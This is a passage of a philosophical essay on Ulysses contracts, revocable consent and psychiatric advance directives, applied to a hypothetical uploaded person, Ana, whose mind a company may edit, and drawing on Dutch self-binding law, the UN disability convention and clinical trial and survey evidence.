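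Davis accepts that the patient refuses competently, but argues that enforcing the contract can still respect her autonomy. He reasons that she has to live over time with the consequences of what others do, so they respect her by letting her shape her circumstances as she wishes over time, not just by following her past or present wishes. A Ulysses contract gives her a way to do that. This fits bipolar disorder rather well, since a man can insult his colleagues and spend his savings in one manic week, then deal with the results for years. An earlier paper, *Reviving Ulysses Contracts* (2003), also defended the contracts as a form of planning for the future, and argued that enforcing some of them is only weak paternalism, which is much easier to justify than overriding a competent adult for her own good.

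The argument is most convincing when the patient wants the same thing before and after the episode, so that a week of refusal conflicts with years of the opposite wish. An edit can artificially produce that agreement. Suppose Ana signs up for the devotion edit on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, but the company edits her anyway and she is glad of it for forty years. In a sense her life has gone as she wished over time, but the company's edit caused her to have that wish for those forty years.

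Franklin-Hall proposes a condition that handles this better. An earlier instruction can bind a person who now refuses "only insofar as" it expresses the values still attributable to her better than her refusal does. The instruction doesn't take priority merely because it came first. On Friday Ana still cares about her savings, her sleep and her sister, and Monday's instruction expresses that better than "stop" does. If she had really stopped caring about them by Friday, the instruction would express values she no longer held, and the technician couldn't hold her to it. Her gladness after a devotion edit doesn't help the company either, because the condition uses the values she has when she refuses.

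Verbeek's example shows why this is plausible. Mark is eleven and thinks girls are "yucky", but he has noticed that slightly older boys become infatuated with them, and he expects to do the same. He shouldn't commit himself to lifelong chastity. Unlike Ulysses, who distrusts the judgement he will have outside the bar, Mark has no reason to distrust his judgement at sixteen, because what is good for him will have changed by then.

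The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart. A gambler gripped by a craving may still value her savings, or she may only remember valuing them. People will disagree about what remains attributable to her in exactly the cases where someone wants to enforce a contract. Franklin-Hall's "only insofar as" also states only a necessary condition for a contract's authority, so a contract that met it could still lack authority for another reason, such as coercion.

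### Present dissent and the Subtle Sirens

All of these arguments conflict with a simple rule that most people follow without thinking, which is that present dissent outweighs past consent. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty gives the example of Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and arranges for a friend to pierce his ear. On the day, he worries that he isn't cool enough and calls it off. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at the last moment and always regrets it afterwards, but it would still be wrong for the friend to pierce his ear. Dougherty concludes that, outside binding contracts, the rule holds as long as the dissent is "well-formed", meaning that the person is in a suitable state of mind when she withdraws consent. Other considerations may still outweigh the dissent, as when someone running from a violent mob crosses a neighbour's lawn without permission.

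It is hard to say why Alfred's present wishes should override his earlier decision. Respect for his autonomy doesn't explain it, because the earlier decision was also his own. Nor can we treat Alfred at each moment as a separate person who must consent for himself. If he were, a promise he made today could no more bind him tomorrow than it could bind his neighbour.

So Dougherty defends the rule as more useful than one under which nobody can take back consent. Making consent irrevocable would have some advantages, since Alfred would get his earring and his friend wouldn't waste an afternoon. But people make mistakes, and being stuck with unwanted access to one's body or home is usually worse than missing out on something one wanted. Antonio, deeply in love, tells his boyfriend that he may enter his home whenever he likes. If consent were irrevocable, the boyfriend would still have permission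 to enter after they broke up and became bitter enemies a little later.

The revocable rule is also easier to follow. Maria invites Daniel home from a bar for sex, but changes her mind before they arrive. If her first consent were irrevocable unless she had attached a condition, whether it still stood would depend on exactly what she said in the bar, where both of them had been drinking. If present dissent overrides past consent, her refusal settles the question, and it is easier to convict a man who ignores it. A third rule might combine all her past and present attitudes into one overall verdict, but nobody knows how to weigh them. Dougherty admits that his argument rests partly on guesswork about how people would behave under other rules, and that it needs support from a broader moral theory about which useful rules are binding.

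This defence depends on facts about human life, so it might not apply to uploaded people. A host could keep an exact recording of what Ana said on Monday, and perhaps of her state of mind at the time, so poor memory would matter much less. Dougherty does allow exceptions where the evidence is clear, as with a written lease, which a landlord can't break by evicting the tenant on a whim. But those exceptions suit cases in which one side relies heavily on the consent and the other has little to lose by being held to it. Ana has a great deal to lose, and she may not be able to recognise a mistake after the edit. The host could also forge the recording. So the rule seems at least as useful for her as for Alfred.

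Much still depends on what counts as well-formed. Dougherty thinks that a surgeon may plausibly carry on when a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic begs for it to stop, because pain and fear have disturbed the patient's mind. The philosopher Andy Egan proposed a harder case, the Subtle Sirens. Their song changes what listeners want without driving them mad, and the listeners calmly and rationally set about spending their lives listening to it. Odysseus wants to get home to his wife and son, so he tells his sailors in advance not to untie him. When he hears the song, he changes his mind and reasonably asks them to let him go.

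Dougherty thinks the sailors must untie Ulysses if he asks to be released. He argues that holding a rational person against his present will amounts to kidnapping, even if that person agreed to it earlier. In a casual show of hands at the 2013 Bellingham Summer Philosophy Conference, the audience voted 27 to 10 that the sailors may keep him tied up.

A vote of thirty-seven people at one conference is weak evidence, though the majority had a reasonable case. The song changes Odysseus only temporarily, so if the sailors keep him tied up for a few hours, he will have his old life back and be pleased about it. If the change were permanent, they would have to hold him for the rest of his life to keep him from the island, and he would never thank them. Someone could consistently vote to keep him tied up in the first case and to release him in the second.

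Like the devotion edit, the song comes from outside, leaves the listener calm, and gives him something new to live for. But Odysseus makes his contract to keep the values he has. If Ana signs up for the devotion edit and tells the company to ignore her second thoughts, it is as if she told the crew to anchor beside the island and hold her there until the song had worked. The 27 who would keep Odysseus at the mast don't have to accept Ana's contract, and if their reason was that he should get his own values back, they should reject it.

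### Consent and the body

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, goes further than Dougherty and argues that even a disturbed person's refusal withdraws consent. Her main example is a video that went viral in 2013. A woman called Jessica stands on a cliff, harnessed for a canyon swing with a hundred-metre drop. Terrified, she says she no longer wants to jump. Her boyfriend, Clayton, assures her that he won't push her, then pushes her and laughs. Viewers called him a monster. Jessica later said in an interview that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he did.

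Sun thinks that Clayton still wronged her, even though she was glad afterwards. Sun also disagrees with Dougherty about the surgeon. She thinks the standards for giving consent should be high and those for withdrawing it low, because acting on someone's body without consent is a serious wrong, whereas holding back after they have consented usually isn't. Suppose a woman agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, and then finds she is too afraid to go through with it. If her partner carries on, he rapes her, however disturbed her state of mind. The example is powerful, but it is less clear what it implies for Ahab, who may die if the sailors hold back.

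One of Sun's arguments is that a person can know enough to consent to something but not enough to give up the power to withdraw that consent. Jessica could learn all she needs to know about canyon swinging by watching dozens of videos and talking to friends who were glad to be pushed, but she still wouldn't know how she would feel on the edge. Similarly, a woman may know everything about a dress and be well placed to agree to wear it today, but not to agree to wear it unaltered at a gala in a year, when her body or taste may have changed. Such consent is valid until the person withdraws it.

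This argument is weaker against Ana's Monday instruction than against Jessica's. Ana has felt the craving hundreds of times and knows what Friday night is like, but she doesn't know how she will feel without the craving.

Sun's other argument would apply even to a perfectly informed person. She borrows an account of bodily integrity from the legal scholars Jonathan Herring and Jesse Wall, for whom the body is the "point of integration" between a person's subjective experience and the rest of the world. Autonomy gives priority to the values a person holds when she is calm, even if she has temporarily lost sight of them, while bodily integrity concerns how she experiences her body right now. Sun thinks the power to consent protects both, and that people have no authority to stop their future selves from protecting their bodies. She compares Jessica to Derek Parfit's young nobleman, who tries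 to bind his more conservative later self to give away an inheritance.

To show that this is a separate interest, Sun describes a woman who has told her family to hospitalize her if she ever becomes suicidal. She has a breakdown, and they commit her while she begs them not to. On most accounts of autonomy, they have respected hers. If consent protected only autonomy, her pleas would carry little moral weight. But her family feel something like guilt, and Sun takes this as evidence that they have infringed a real claim, even though they did the right thing overall. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people also feel awful when they merely watch someone they love suffer. Sun's conclusion still allows that overriding the refusal may be justified, but the danger to the woman's life has to justify it, because her earlier instructions no longer count as consent.

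Sun restricts her argument to consent about bodies and doesn't discuss people without one. She accepts that consent about property can be irrevocable, as when someone gives a gift. A company could argue that Ana's permission to change her file is like a gift, because she has no biological body and is a file on a server. But if Ana is conscious, the file carries her thoughts and feelings, and her relationship to it is different from owning a coat. She may also have a virtual or robotic body through which she sees and touches things. Sun's argument should protect that body directly if Ana experiences it as her own, though the edit wouldn't change it.

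There is still a good case for extending the argument to Ana's mind. On this account, the body matters because a person interacts with the world through it. An edit changes the person directly. It would be very odd if Ana could forbid the technician to tap her virtual shoulder on Friday but not to rewrite what she loves.

Jessica felt the terror of the push, while the technician could pause Ana, edit her and start her again without her feeling anything. But surgeons who operate on an anaesthetised patient after she has refused also violate her, even though she feels nothing. The patient refused while she was awake, and Ana can refuse before she is paused. So if Sun is right about bodies, people who run uploads have good reason to treat refusals of edits in the same way. Readers who find Sun's argument unconvincing for bodies won't be persuaded by extending it to uploads.

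### "Edit me even if I later refuse"

Ana's Monday instruction is the best case for enforcing a Ulysses contract about an edit. The delay is short, she knows the state she will be in, and the refusal comes from the craving she wants to lose. Franklin-Hall's condition supports going ahead with the edit. Dougherty's rule supports honouring Ana's refusal unless the craving has disturbed her mind enough to make that refusal ill-formed, and most cravings probably don't. On Sun's view, if it extends to minds, the technician would be acting without consent and would need some other justification, such as preventing serious harm to Ana.

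Ana's reasons on Friday matter. Suppose she has just read that two people lost all interest in their work after the same edit. That is new information that her decision on Monday didn't take into account, though she may be using it as an excuse. Schelling imagines contracts that let others lock up a smoker until he has gone thirty days without smoking, but he adds that somebody must check what the smoker is screaming about. If he is screaming only for cigarettes, the authorities can certify that all is well. Ana would need at least a check like that, done by somebody the company doesn't pay.

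Holding a person also differs from changing her. Homer's sailors untie Odysseus a few minutes later with his mind unchanged, and he can tell them if they were wrong to hold him. The technician, however, removes the state in which Ana objected. Her older values survive the craving edit, so she can still judge the result, but she can no longer judge it from that state.

For that reason the technician should first try an outside restraint, like the mast that held Ulysses. Ana could arrange for her bank and the online casinos to lock her out every Friday night and ignore any request to undo this until Saturday. That contract would save most of the money and some of the sleep without altering her mind. A contract to edit her would be justified only if the milder one had failed. She could also agree to a penalty for refusing. Dougherty suggests that Alfred could promise not to back out and agree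 to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he does. He could still refuse, but he would have a reason not to. Ana might give her sister some money to donate to a political party Ana dislikes if Ana refuses on Friday. The penalty has to be modest, because a severe one would be coercive.

Now suppose she signs the same contract for the devotion edit. On Monday she is lonely and says yes. On Tuesday she is still lonely but has changed her mind. She isn't ill, and nothing is impairing her judgment. Her values are the same as on Monday, and there is no reason to think Monday's answer expresses them better. The company could dismiss her doubts as nerves, like Alfred's. Even if it were right, it would have to stop, just as Alfred's friend has to put the needle away. And because the company gains from the edit, it is the last party that should decide which of her doubts are real.

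### "Never let me undo the edit"

Suppose Ana also tells the technician never to reverse the craving edit, even if she asks. She is afraid that in some dull week she will miss the excitement and want it back. This contract covers the rest of her life rather than one bad Friday, and an uploaded person's life could be very long.

Ten years later, Ana notices that she has lost her patience for long archive searches, and she traces this to the edit. She is calm, she has lived with the result, and she is judging it by values she already held when she signed. Franklin-Hall's condition now supports her later request. Sun's point about information is also much stronger than it was on Friday, because before the edit Ana was more like Jessica reading about cliffs and had no experience of being without the craving.

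Schelling describes a man who arranges to pay a heavy penalty if anyone catches him smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke, or that someone has invented harmless tobacco. He needs a way out that he can't abuse whenever he wants a cigarette. Schelling notes that the law often deals with haste by imposing delays, and he considers making people ratify a contract three times, with intervals in between. Ana could instruct the technician to reverse the edit only if she asks three times over three months. That would stop her from reversing it because of one dull week, but still let her act on a settled change of mind.

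A no-undo clause on the devotion edit would have no effect while the edit worked, because devoted Ana wouldn't ask to undo it. It would matter only if her devotion faded, or if the company treated her so badly that she began to doubt it anyway. The clause would then protect the company just when she had a chance to recover. Schelling warns that once the law lets people bind themselves, the wrong self may do the binding first, and Mr Hyde may oblige Dr Jekyll to keep a supply of the potion. Even if Ana refused to sign the clause before the edit, devoted Ana would gladly sign it the morning after.

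In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered the extreme case of a man who sells himself into slavery. Society leaves people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but this man gives up all later use of his liberty, so respect for it is no reason to enforce the sale. Mill denied that the principle of freedom could require that he be "free not to be free". The devotion edit alone doesn't go quite that far, since devoted Ana may still resign or ask for her old values back. The clause takes away her right to ask, and with it her best chance of ever wanting to resign.

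Mill's argument should not rule out common irreversible choices such as donating a kidney or being sterilised. A kidney donor, for example, keeps the judgement with which she will make every other choice. A no-undo clause on the craving edit is fairly close to kidney donation, and is at worst unwise. On the devotion edit, the clause would fix the values by which Ana decides where to work, whom to trust and whether to complain. She would still make minor choices for herself, so she wouldn't quite be Mill's slave, but she would be much closer to the slave than to the donor.

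The law draws a similar line, roughly between making people pay for breaking a promise and making them keep it. *Binding Future Selves* (2014) says that contract law "is not sympathetic to regret", and people often have to honour agreements they wish they hadn't made. But Dougherty notes that courts are reluctant to order specific performance, which requires a person to do what she promised, when the contract concerns her own person. A singer who walks out may have to pay damages, but a court won't normally make her sing. The United States doesn't allow people to volunteer for involuntary servitude. Schelling adds that a customer of an American "fat farm" can agree to pay only if the farm manages to keep him, but the farm can't lock the door when he asks to leave.

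Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, thinks it right that contract law leaves people more room to change their minds than the morality of promising does. People change their minds because they are still thinking, and a liberal state shouldn't take the view that a stable character is better than one that keeps developing. On this approach, if Ana refuses the edit on Friday, the company might recover the cost of its preparations, but no court should order her to go through with it.

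The company might cite the army, which Schelling gives as a way around these rules. A recruit who wants discipline can enlist, and the army can hold him to it because it has its own interest in keeping him. The company also has an interest in keeping devoted workers. But the army takes a soldier for a fixed term, and he is still free to hate it while he serves.

Schelling thinks the strongest objection to self-binding is that other people will start to demand it. A Los Angeles judge once offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail, on condition that she had herself sterilised. If no-undo clauses were available, hosts could make them a condition of service. It wouldn't be enough for courts to refuse to enforce these clauses, as they refuse to enforce the fat farm's locked door. A customer of the fat farm can walk out once nobody stops him, but Ana can't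 reverse an edit by herself, so a host could keep her as she is by doing nothing. To be able to change her mind, she would need a legal right to have the host undo the edit when she asks.

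## Psychiatric advance directives in law and practice

J.S. was 24 and had schizophrenia. The drug Prolixin relieved his psychotic symptoms but also gave him tardive dyskinesia, a progressive disorder in which the legs, arms and tongue move uncontrollably. His therapist heard of an experimental programme that might reduce the movements, and J.S. signed the consent forms. The programme began by taking him off all his medication. Without Prolixin he became psychotic again, and he refused the experimental drug. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent didn't override this refusal, and the unit withdrew him. When he was back on Prolixin and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

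*Can a Subject Consent to a 'Ulysses Contract'?* (Winston, Winston and colleagues, 1982) describes the case of J.S., which Futility Closet summarises in *The Ulysses Contract*. The lawyer had a fair point, since a person who signs a consent form isn't, by that act alone, telling anyone to ignore a later refusal. But if J.S.'s refusals counted while he was unmedicated, he might never be able to take part, because the first step of the programme produced the state in which he refused the second. Editing an uploaded mind in stages could cause the same problem if the first stage changed the person who had to agree to the next.

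J.S. would have benefited from a document, written while he was well, that addressed his refusal in advance. Clinicians and patients have argued since the 1970s for such documents, which are the closest thing to a working precedent for Ana's Monday instruction.

### Writing, activating and revoking a directive

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who has capacity states how others should treat her in a future mental health crisis. Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons*, trace the idea to the anti-psychiatry movement, whose members wanted protection from psychiatrists. Patients very rarely use directives to refuse all treatment, though some doctors still worry that they will. Researchers in the United States, Britain and India analysed 402 directives and found no general refusals. In one set of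 106, 81% of the writers agreed in advance to particular drugs, 64% refused particular drugs and 72% refused electroconvulsive therapy. People also list the hospitals they prefer, the visitors they don't want and who should look after their pets.

Far more people want a directive than have one. In a survey of 1,011 patients in five American cities, 66% to 77% said they would write one if somebody helped them, but only 4% to 13% had done so. In a randomised trial with 469 people, 61% of those offered a guided session completed a directive, compared with 3% of the others.

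Scholten and colleagues favour a model in which a directive takes effect only when the patient can't make the decision at hand, even with support. A clinician talks to her for 20 to 30 minutes to find out whether she can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her, reason about it and express a choice. If she can, her present decision stands, whatever she wrote earlier. If she can't, somebody else decides for her, trying to choose as she would if she were competent. The directive is the best evidence of that, so it comes first, followed by things she said while competent, then her general values, and only then what her doctors think would be good for her.

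Clinicians sometimes never see a patient's directive during a crisis, and they do not always follow it when they have read it. In an American study of 90 crises in which the treatment team consulted a directive, the care matched 67% of the instructions on average, about the same as for directives in non-psychiatric medicine.

*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, describes three differences between self-binding directives and ordinary ones. A patient can write and sign an ordinary directive alone, but a member of the treatment team must also sign a self-binding one. In a self-binding directive, the patient agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment, and she can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. J.S. would have needed a self-binding directive, because with only an ordinary statement that he wanted the experimental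 drug, the staff might have known his preference without having an instruction to give him the drug while he objected.

When a patient lacks capacity, ordinary and self-binding directives differ less than they seem to, because under the model just described clinicians may follow either kind against her present wishes. A self-binding directive explicitly permits the use of force, and it is most controversial when the patient still has capacity and refuses.

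### When clinicians may override a directive

Legal systems differ on how far a directive binds a doctor who disagrees with it. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (August 2025) compares Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and finds that all three treat an advance refusal of non-psychiatric care as binding, even if the patient may die as a result. Only Germany treats psychiatric refusals the same way. Swiss clinicians can override a well-considered psychiatric directive if the patient meets the criteria for involuntary commitment, which she can do without having lost capacity. Dutch clinicians can also override a directive in cases of involuntary treatment.

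Scotland takes a middle course. According to *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts*, clinicians and the mental health tribunal must consider a patient's advance statement, but may depart from it if they respect the principles of the mental health law and record their reasons. Few Scottish patients have written an advance statement.

Louisiana law requires a clinician to certify that a person has capacity when she writes an advance directive about mental health treatment, but not when she writes one about physical health. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, cite this statute as an example of the view that people with mental illness lack insight even when they are well. The requirement may have a practical benefit, since a certificate makes it harder to argue during a crisis that the directive was never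 valid. But if that were its only purpose, the state would require a certificate for both kinds of directive.

*The PACT advance decision-making template*, a 2020 study that prepared for reform in England and Wales, argues that psychiatric patients should have formal advance decisions like those available for physical illness. The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law that October, provides for advance choice documents, in which people record while they have capacity what they would want if they became seriously ill. Health services have to offer help with writing these documents, and clinicians have to take them into account, but they are not self-binding directives in the Dutch sense. The government planned to bring the Act into force in stages over about ten years, so the reform was still at an early stage in 2026.

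### The Dutch self-binding directive

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with explicit rules for self-binding, which it introduced in 2008 and revised in 2020. Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation website, carries the text of the current law with proposed changes marked. A patient aged sixteen or over who can reasonably judge her own interests draws up the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. They must describe the circumstances in which she needs compulsory care to prevent serious harm and those in which it must end, the kinds of care she accepts, how long it may last, and how long the directive stays valid. An independent doctor or another approved expert states whether she can judge her interests in the matter. The patient, her clinician and the institution's medical director then sign the directive.

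To withdraw the directive, the patient has to go through the same steps. This stops her from withdrawing it during a manic episode, because the independent doctor wouldn't confirm that she could judge her interests. It also seems to mean that a patient who is well and has changed her mind needs two other people's signatures. That may be tolerable when the signers are doctors with little to gain from treating her. But if Ana needed her host's signature to withdraw from the devotion edit, the host could veto her withdrawal.

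A signed directive doesn't allow clinicians to act on their own. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, describe the usual procedure. An independent psychiatrist examines the patient, a care manager proposes a plan, and a public prosecutor petitions a civil judge. The judge checks whether the patient has a mental disorder, whether it creates a risk of harm to the patient or others, and whether the proposed care is proportionate, including whether anything milder would work. One stated purpose of the care may be to restore the patient's autonomy as far as possible.

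These safeguards are strong but slow. A patient can become severely ill within a few days, and the court may take longer. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients who had such a directive, thirteen professionals who had worked with one, and a policy expert. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but the authorisation did not arrive within three days, as it should have. Few patients have a self-binding directive, and clinicians rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) had already warned that too many detailed rules could undermine the power that self-binding was supposed to give patients. Nauta and Meynen report that critics have since called the 2020 law a "bureaucratic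 monster".

A draft bill, Internetconsultatie.nl's *wijziging van de Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, would let the responsible clinician begin temporary compulsory care as soon as the prosecutor filed the petition, and continue it until the judge ruled. The clinician could do this only if the circumstances described in the directive had arisen and the patient also met the ordinary criteria for compulsory care, including serious harm.

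The harm criterion could defeat the purpose of a directive for some patients. One told van Melle and colleagues that doctors used to wait until she was a danger to herself or others, but "I just don't reach that level". She wanted treatment earlier than the law would otherwise allow. An early Dutch proposal, *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry*, would have allowed this, because it covered admission even when the patient didn't meet the legal test of danger. If a court insists on that test, her directive may influence which drugs she gets without getting her treated any earlier.

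It is also hard to decide when a directive should take effect. The same patient's directive allows for "a bit of excitement", and she wasn't sure where that ends and a mild manic state begins. Another patient said that when her sister rang the clinic to report that things were going badly, staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. In a third case, a woman had used her directive to request medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team took a week to tell the ward that the directive existed.

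Almost nobody in the study raised philosophers' fundamental objections, such as the worry that people have a right to change their minds. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that these concerns may not apply in practice. The sample is weak evidence for that, because the researchers recruited only people who had a directive or had treated somebody with one. A patient who thought the idea wrong would have been unlikely to sign a directive.

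### The dispute over the disability convention

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities promises disabled people equal legal capacity, which is the power to hold and exercise rights, for instance by agreeing to treatment or refusing it. The committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that everybody has this power, however poor their decision-making skills, and keeps it during a crisis. It called on governments to stop letting some people decide for others and to help people make their own decisions instead.

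The committee also says that disabled people have a right to plan ahead. Scholten and colleagues argue that this right is hard to reconcile with always treating a patient's present refusal as an exercise of her legal capacity, because the refusal would then revoke whatever she wrote earlier. A directive would work only if she couldn't express a preference, for example because she was in a coma, or if her preferences were too confused to interpret. People in a psychiatric crisis usually express their preferences very clearly, which is why they wanted a directive.

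Scholten and colleagues illustrate what this would mean with two invented patients based on their clinical experience. Daniel, who is 23 and has schizophrenia, has stopped taking his medication and has been bashing his head against a wall. In hospital he shouts that the psychiatrist wants to poison him. His sister brings out a directive he wrote about a year earlier, requesting a low dose of a drug such as olanzapine and refusing haloperidol because of its side effects. Debby, who is 46 and has bipolar disorder, agreed in a joint crisis plan to avoid certain people during a manic episode, especially her ex-husband Jason. Now she is manic, Jason is due that evening, and she threatens to leave if the staff don't let him in.

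The committee would let Daniel go without the drug and let Debby see Jason. Scholten and colleagues point out that the staff would do the same if neither patient had written anything. They think the staff should try to carry out the plans if support fails to restore the patients' capacity. With Daniel, the staff could end the interview, let him calm down and try to persuade him later, using force only as a last resort and only if the benefits clearly outweighed the harm. If they couldn't talk Debby out of the meeting, they might arrange for a trusted member of staff to sit in on it. This compromises her plan, but barring Jason might make her walk out and meet him alone.

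The committee still has a real grievance. Dutch compulsory care is for people with mental disorders, Swiss clinicians can override the directive of someone who still has capacity, and Louisiana requires a certificate only in psychiatric cases. A person without a diagnosis can refuse a sensible treatment for a silly reason without a prosecutor going to court. Scholten and colleagues give what seems to me the right kind of answer, which is that their test of capacity applies to everyone in the same way. Many people with mental disorders pass it, and a substantial share of people without them fail.

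 It meets the charge of discrimination in principle, but it would oblige most governments to rewrite laws that still depend on diagnosis and risk.

The committee has suggested keeping directives without testing anybody's capacity. People could state in the document when it takes effect, and clinicians would act on it then. Ana's instruction to edit her on Friday "whatever she says" is an example. Scholten and colleagues doubt that the committee can consistently make this suggestion. If every clear refusal counts, it is hard to see why a refusal on Friday wouldn't revoke the directive too.

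Some defenders of the convention are more flexible. Once a patient's abilities fall below a threshold, Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner would let a supporter who knows the patient well act on the intentions that best fit the patient's identity. Daniel's sister could then ask for the olanzapine. In practice this comes close to what Scholten and colleagues recommend, but the law would treat her decision as Daniel's own, and they worry that this makes a supporter harder to hold to account. The worry is greater for Ana, because a host that acted as her "supporter" could rewrite her loyalties and describe the result as her decision.

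### What the trials and surveys found

The best single trial of directives comes from France. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) followed 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been admitted to hospital involuntarily within the previous year. The researchers offered half of them, chosen at random, a peer worker's help with preparing a directive. The other half received their usual care and information about directives. Peer workers have experienced mental illness themselves and are employed and trained to support others.

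Within a year, 27.0% of the first group had at least one compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the second, a difference of about 13 percentage points. The first group also reported somewhat milder symptoms and a greater sense of empowerment and recovery. These self-reported results are less reliable than the admissions data, which came from hospital records, because everyone knew which group they were in and about a third of the final interviews are missing.

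The directives didn't keep many people out of hospital. The share with any psychiatric admission was 35.7% in the peer-worker group and 39.9% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups differed in how people were admitted. Of the 70 people admitted in the peer-worker group, 17 went in only as voluntary patients, while all 79 admitted in the comparison group went in involuntarily at least once. Tinland and colleagues think directives may make people more willing to accept admission in a crisis.

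The written directives probably also don't account for most of the difference between the two groups. Just over half of the peer-worker group completed a directive. Only 29 people used one in a crisis, and clinicians complied with it in 22 cases, fewer than the 26-person difference between the groups. Talking through past crises with someone who had been through similar ones may have mattered as much as anything the patients wrote down.

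Earlier trials had similar results. Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Molyneaux and colleagues, which pooled the five most robust trials and found that advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25%. It reached no firm conclusions about symptoms or about patients' relationships with their clinicians. By contrast, Nauta and Meynen report that the Dutch law of 2020, which encourages planning, has not yet reduced coercion, although that was one of its main aims.

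These figures do not show that clinicians may override a refusal. The French trial tested ordinary directives, and it seems to have succeeded largely because fewer people refused. A programme could halve compulsory admissions and still wrong a patient it treated by force. Admission rates are an especially poor measure of self-binding, because a patient who asks for early compulsory treatment and gets it would count as a failure.

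Gergel and colleagues analysed survey evidence on whether patients want this option. In 2017, the charity Bipolar UK asked people on its mailing list about a statement that a person's care plan should stand "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% thought this a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it. Among the supporters who gave clear reasons, 89% mentioned that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. One wrote that giving staff permission to detain her "gives back the power to me".

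Sixty-five of the opponents gave reasons, often more than one. About half had practical concerns, such as forgetting to update the plan after changing their minds. One was afraid of being bound by the plan for ever because her family was very controlling. Twenty-six said that their thinking in a crisis could still be valid, and the same number thought that overruling it would be disrespectful or breach their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed mania, got a lot done during it, and expected a psychiatrist to push for a plan to stop it. A few opponents worried instead that an old plan would prevent doctors from giving the treatment a patient needed.

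The 77% figure probably overstates support among patients in general. Only 5.61% of the people on the list, including carers, completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Supporters can sign a self-binding directive without making anyone else sign one, so the size of the majority matters less than whether opponents can safely refuse, which the person with the controlling family might not be able to do.

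The survey offers little support for overriding a competent refusal. Most respondents seemed to assume that they would have lost the ability to decide about treatment by the time anyone used their directive. They endorsed something closer to the model of Scholten and colleagues than to the contracts some philosophers defend, which would bind a patient who still has capacity.

### Standing and Lawlor's four arguments

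Standing and Lawlor defend such contracts in *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care*, but only for people with severe episodic illness who have relapsed before. Their first argument is the one about degrees of competence, which did little to settle Ana's case on Friday night. Their second is that the contracts protect what matters most to the patient, such as a marriage or career that an episode might wreck.

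The third argument is that the patient gives up little. The restriction is temporary, and she can change or cancel the contract later, so enforcing it is a soft form of paternalism. The fourth concerns clinicians who would rather do nothing than use force. Even if doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, standing by can be just as wrong in a particular case. A doctor who has watched a patient lose her savings in three manic episodes, and has her written request to prevent a fourth, can't assume that leaving her alone is blameless.

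Standing and Lawlor's third argument supports a week on a ward much better than it supports an edit. It depends on the patient regaining the ability to cancel the contract, and a permanent edit may remove her wish to cancel it. The fourth argument supports the craving edit, since Ana loses money and sleep if she is left alone on Friday. It doesn't support the devotion edit, because Ana suffers no comparable harm if the company leaves her as she is. She would still be lonely, but the company could introduce her to people instead of editing her.

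### From repeated episodes to a permanent edit

People who write self-binding directives have usually been ill several times, so they know how their episodes start and which drugs have helped. One Dutch patient told van Melle and colleagues that she learned more each time she fell ill and could put more into her directive afterwards. Doctors also expect that after an episode, patients will again judge things much as they did when they signed. If the doctors acted too early or gave the wrong drug, patients can then say so and rewrite their directives.

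Someone considering her first edit has no earlier edit to learn from, and if the edit is permanent, she will not return to her old way of judging. Dementia directives are also written without an expectation of recovery, and they raise the separate problem of whether earlier wishes are still binding.

Ana's craving edit is fairly close to the clinical case, because she knows her Friday nights well and the edit should leave her with the values she has on Monday. But a patient who asks for olanzapine has usually taken it before and knows how it affected her, while Ana can only guess how the edit will affect her.

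If she tried to write a Dutch directive for the craving edit, she could easily describe the circumstances, and an independent doctor could confirm on Monday that she was capable of deciding. She would get stuck when she had to state how long the intervention may last and when it must end. She could state both for a contract that locked her out of online casinos every Friday night, which is another reason to try the contract first.

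Ana would get stuck earlier with a directive for the devotion edit, because she has no recurring illness whose circumstances she could describe and the edit would not prevent serious harm. The doctor could still truthfully certify that she had capacity, which shows how little a certificate of capacity screens out. Scholten and colleagues also recommend that after any treatment based on a directive, staff ask the patient whether she thought it was appropriate and update the document to reflect her answer. Devoted Ana would say that the edit had gone very well and suggest no changes.

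## Whether earlier wishes still bind after a lasting change

Someone who plans for dementia, unlike a patient who plans for a manic episode, won't recover. By the time anyone acts on her instructions, she may be unable to understand them and may be enjoying a life she once said she would hate. Precedent autonomy is the authority her earlier wishes are supposed to have over her treatment at that point. A permanent edit would leave Ana in a similar position, except that she could still read her old instructions and dispute them.

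### Margo and her critics

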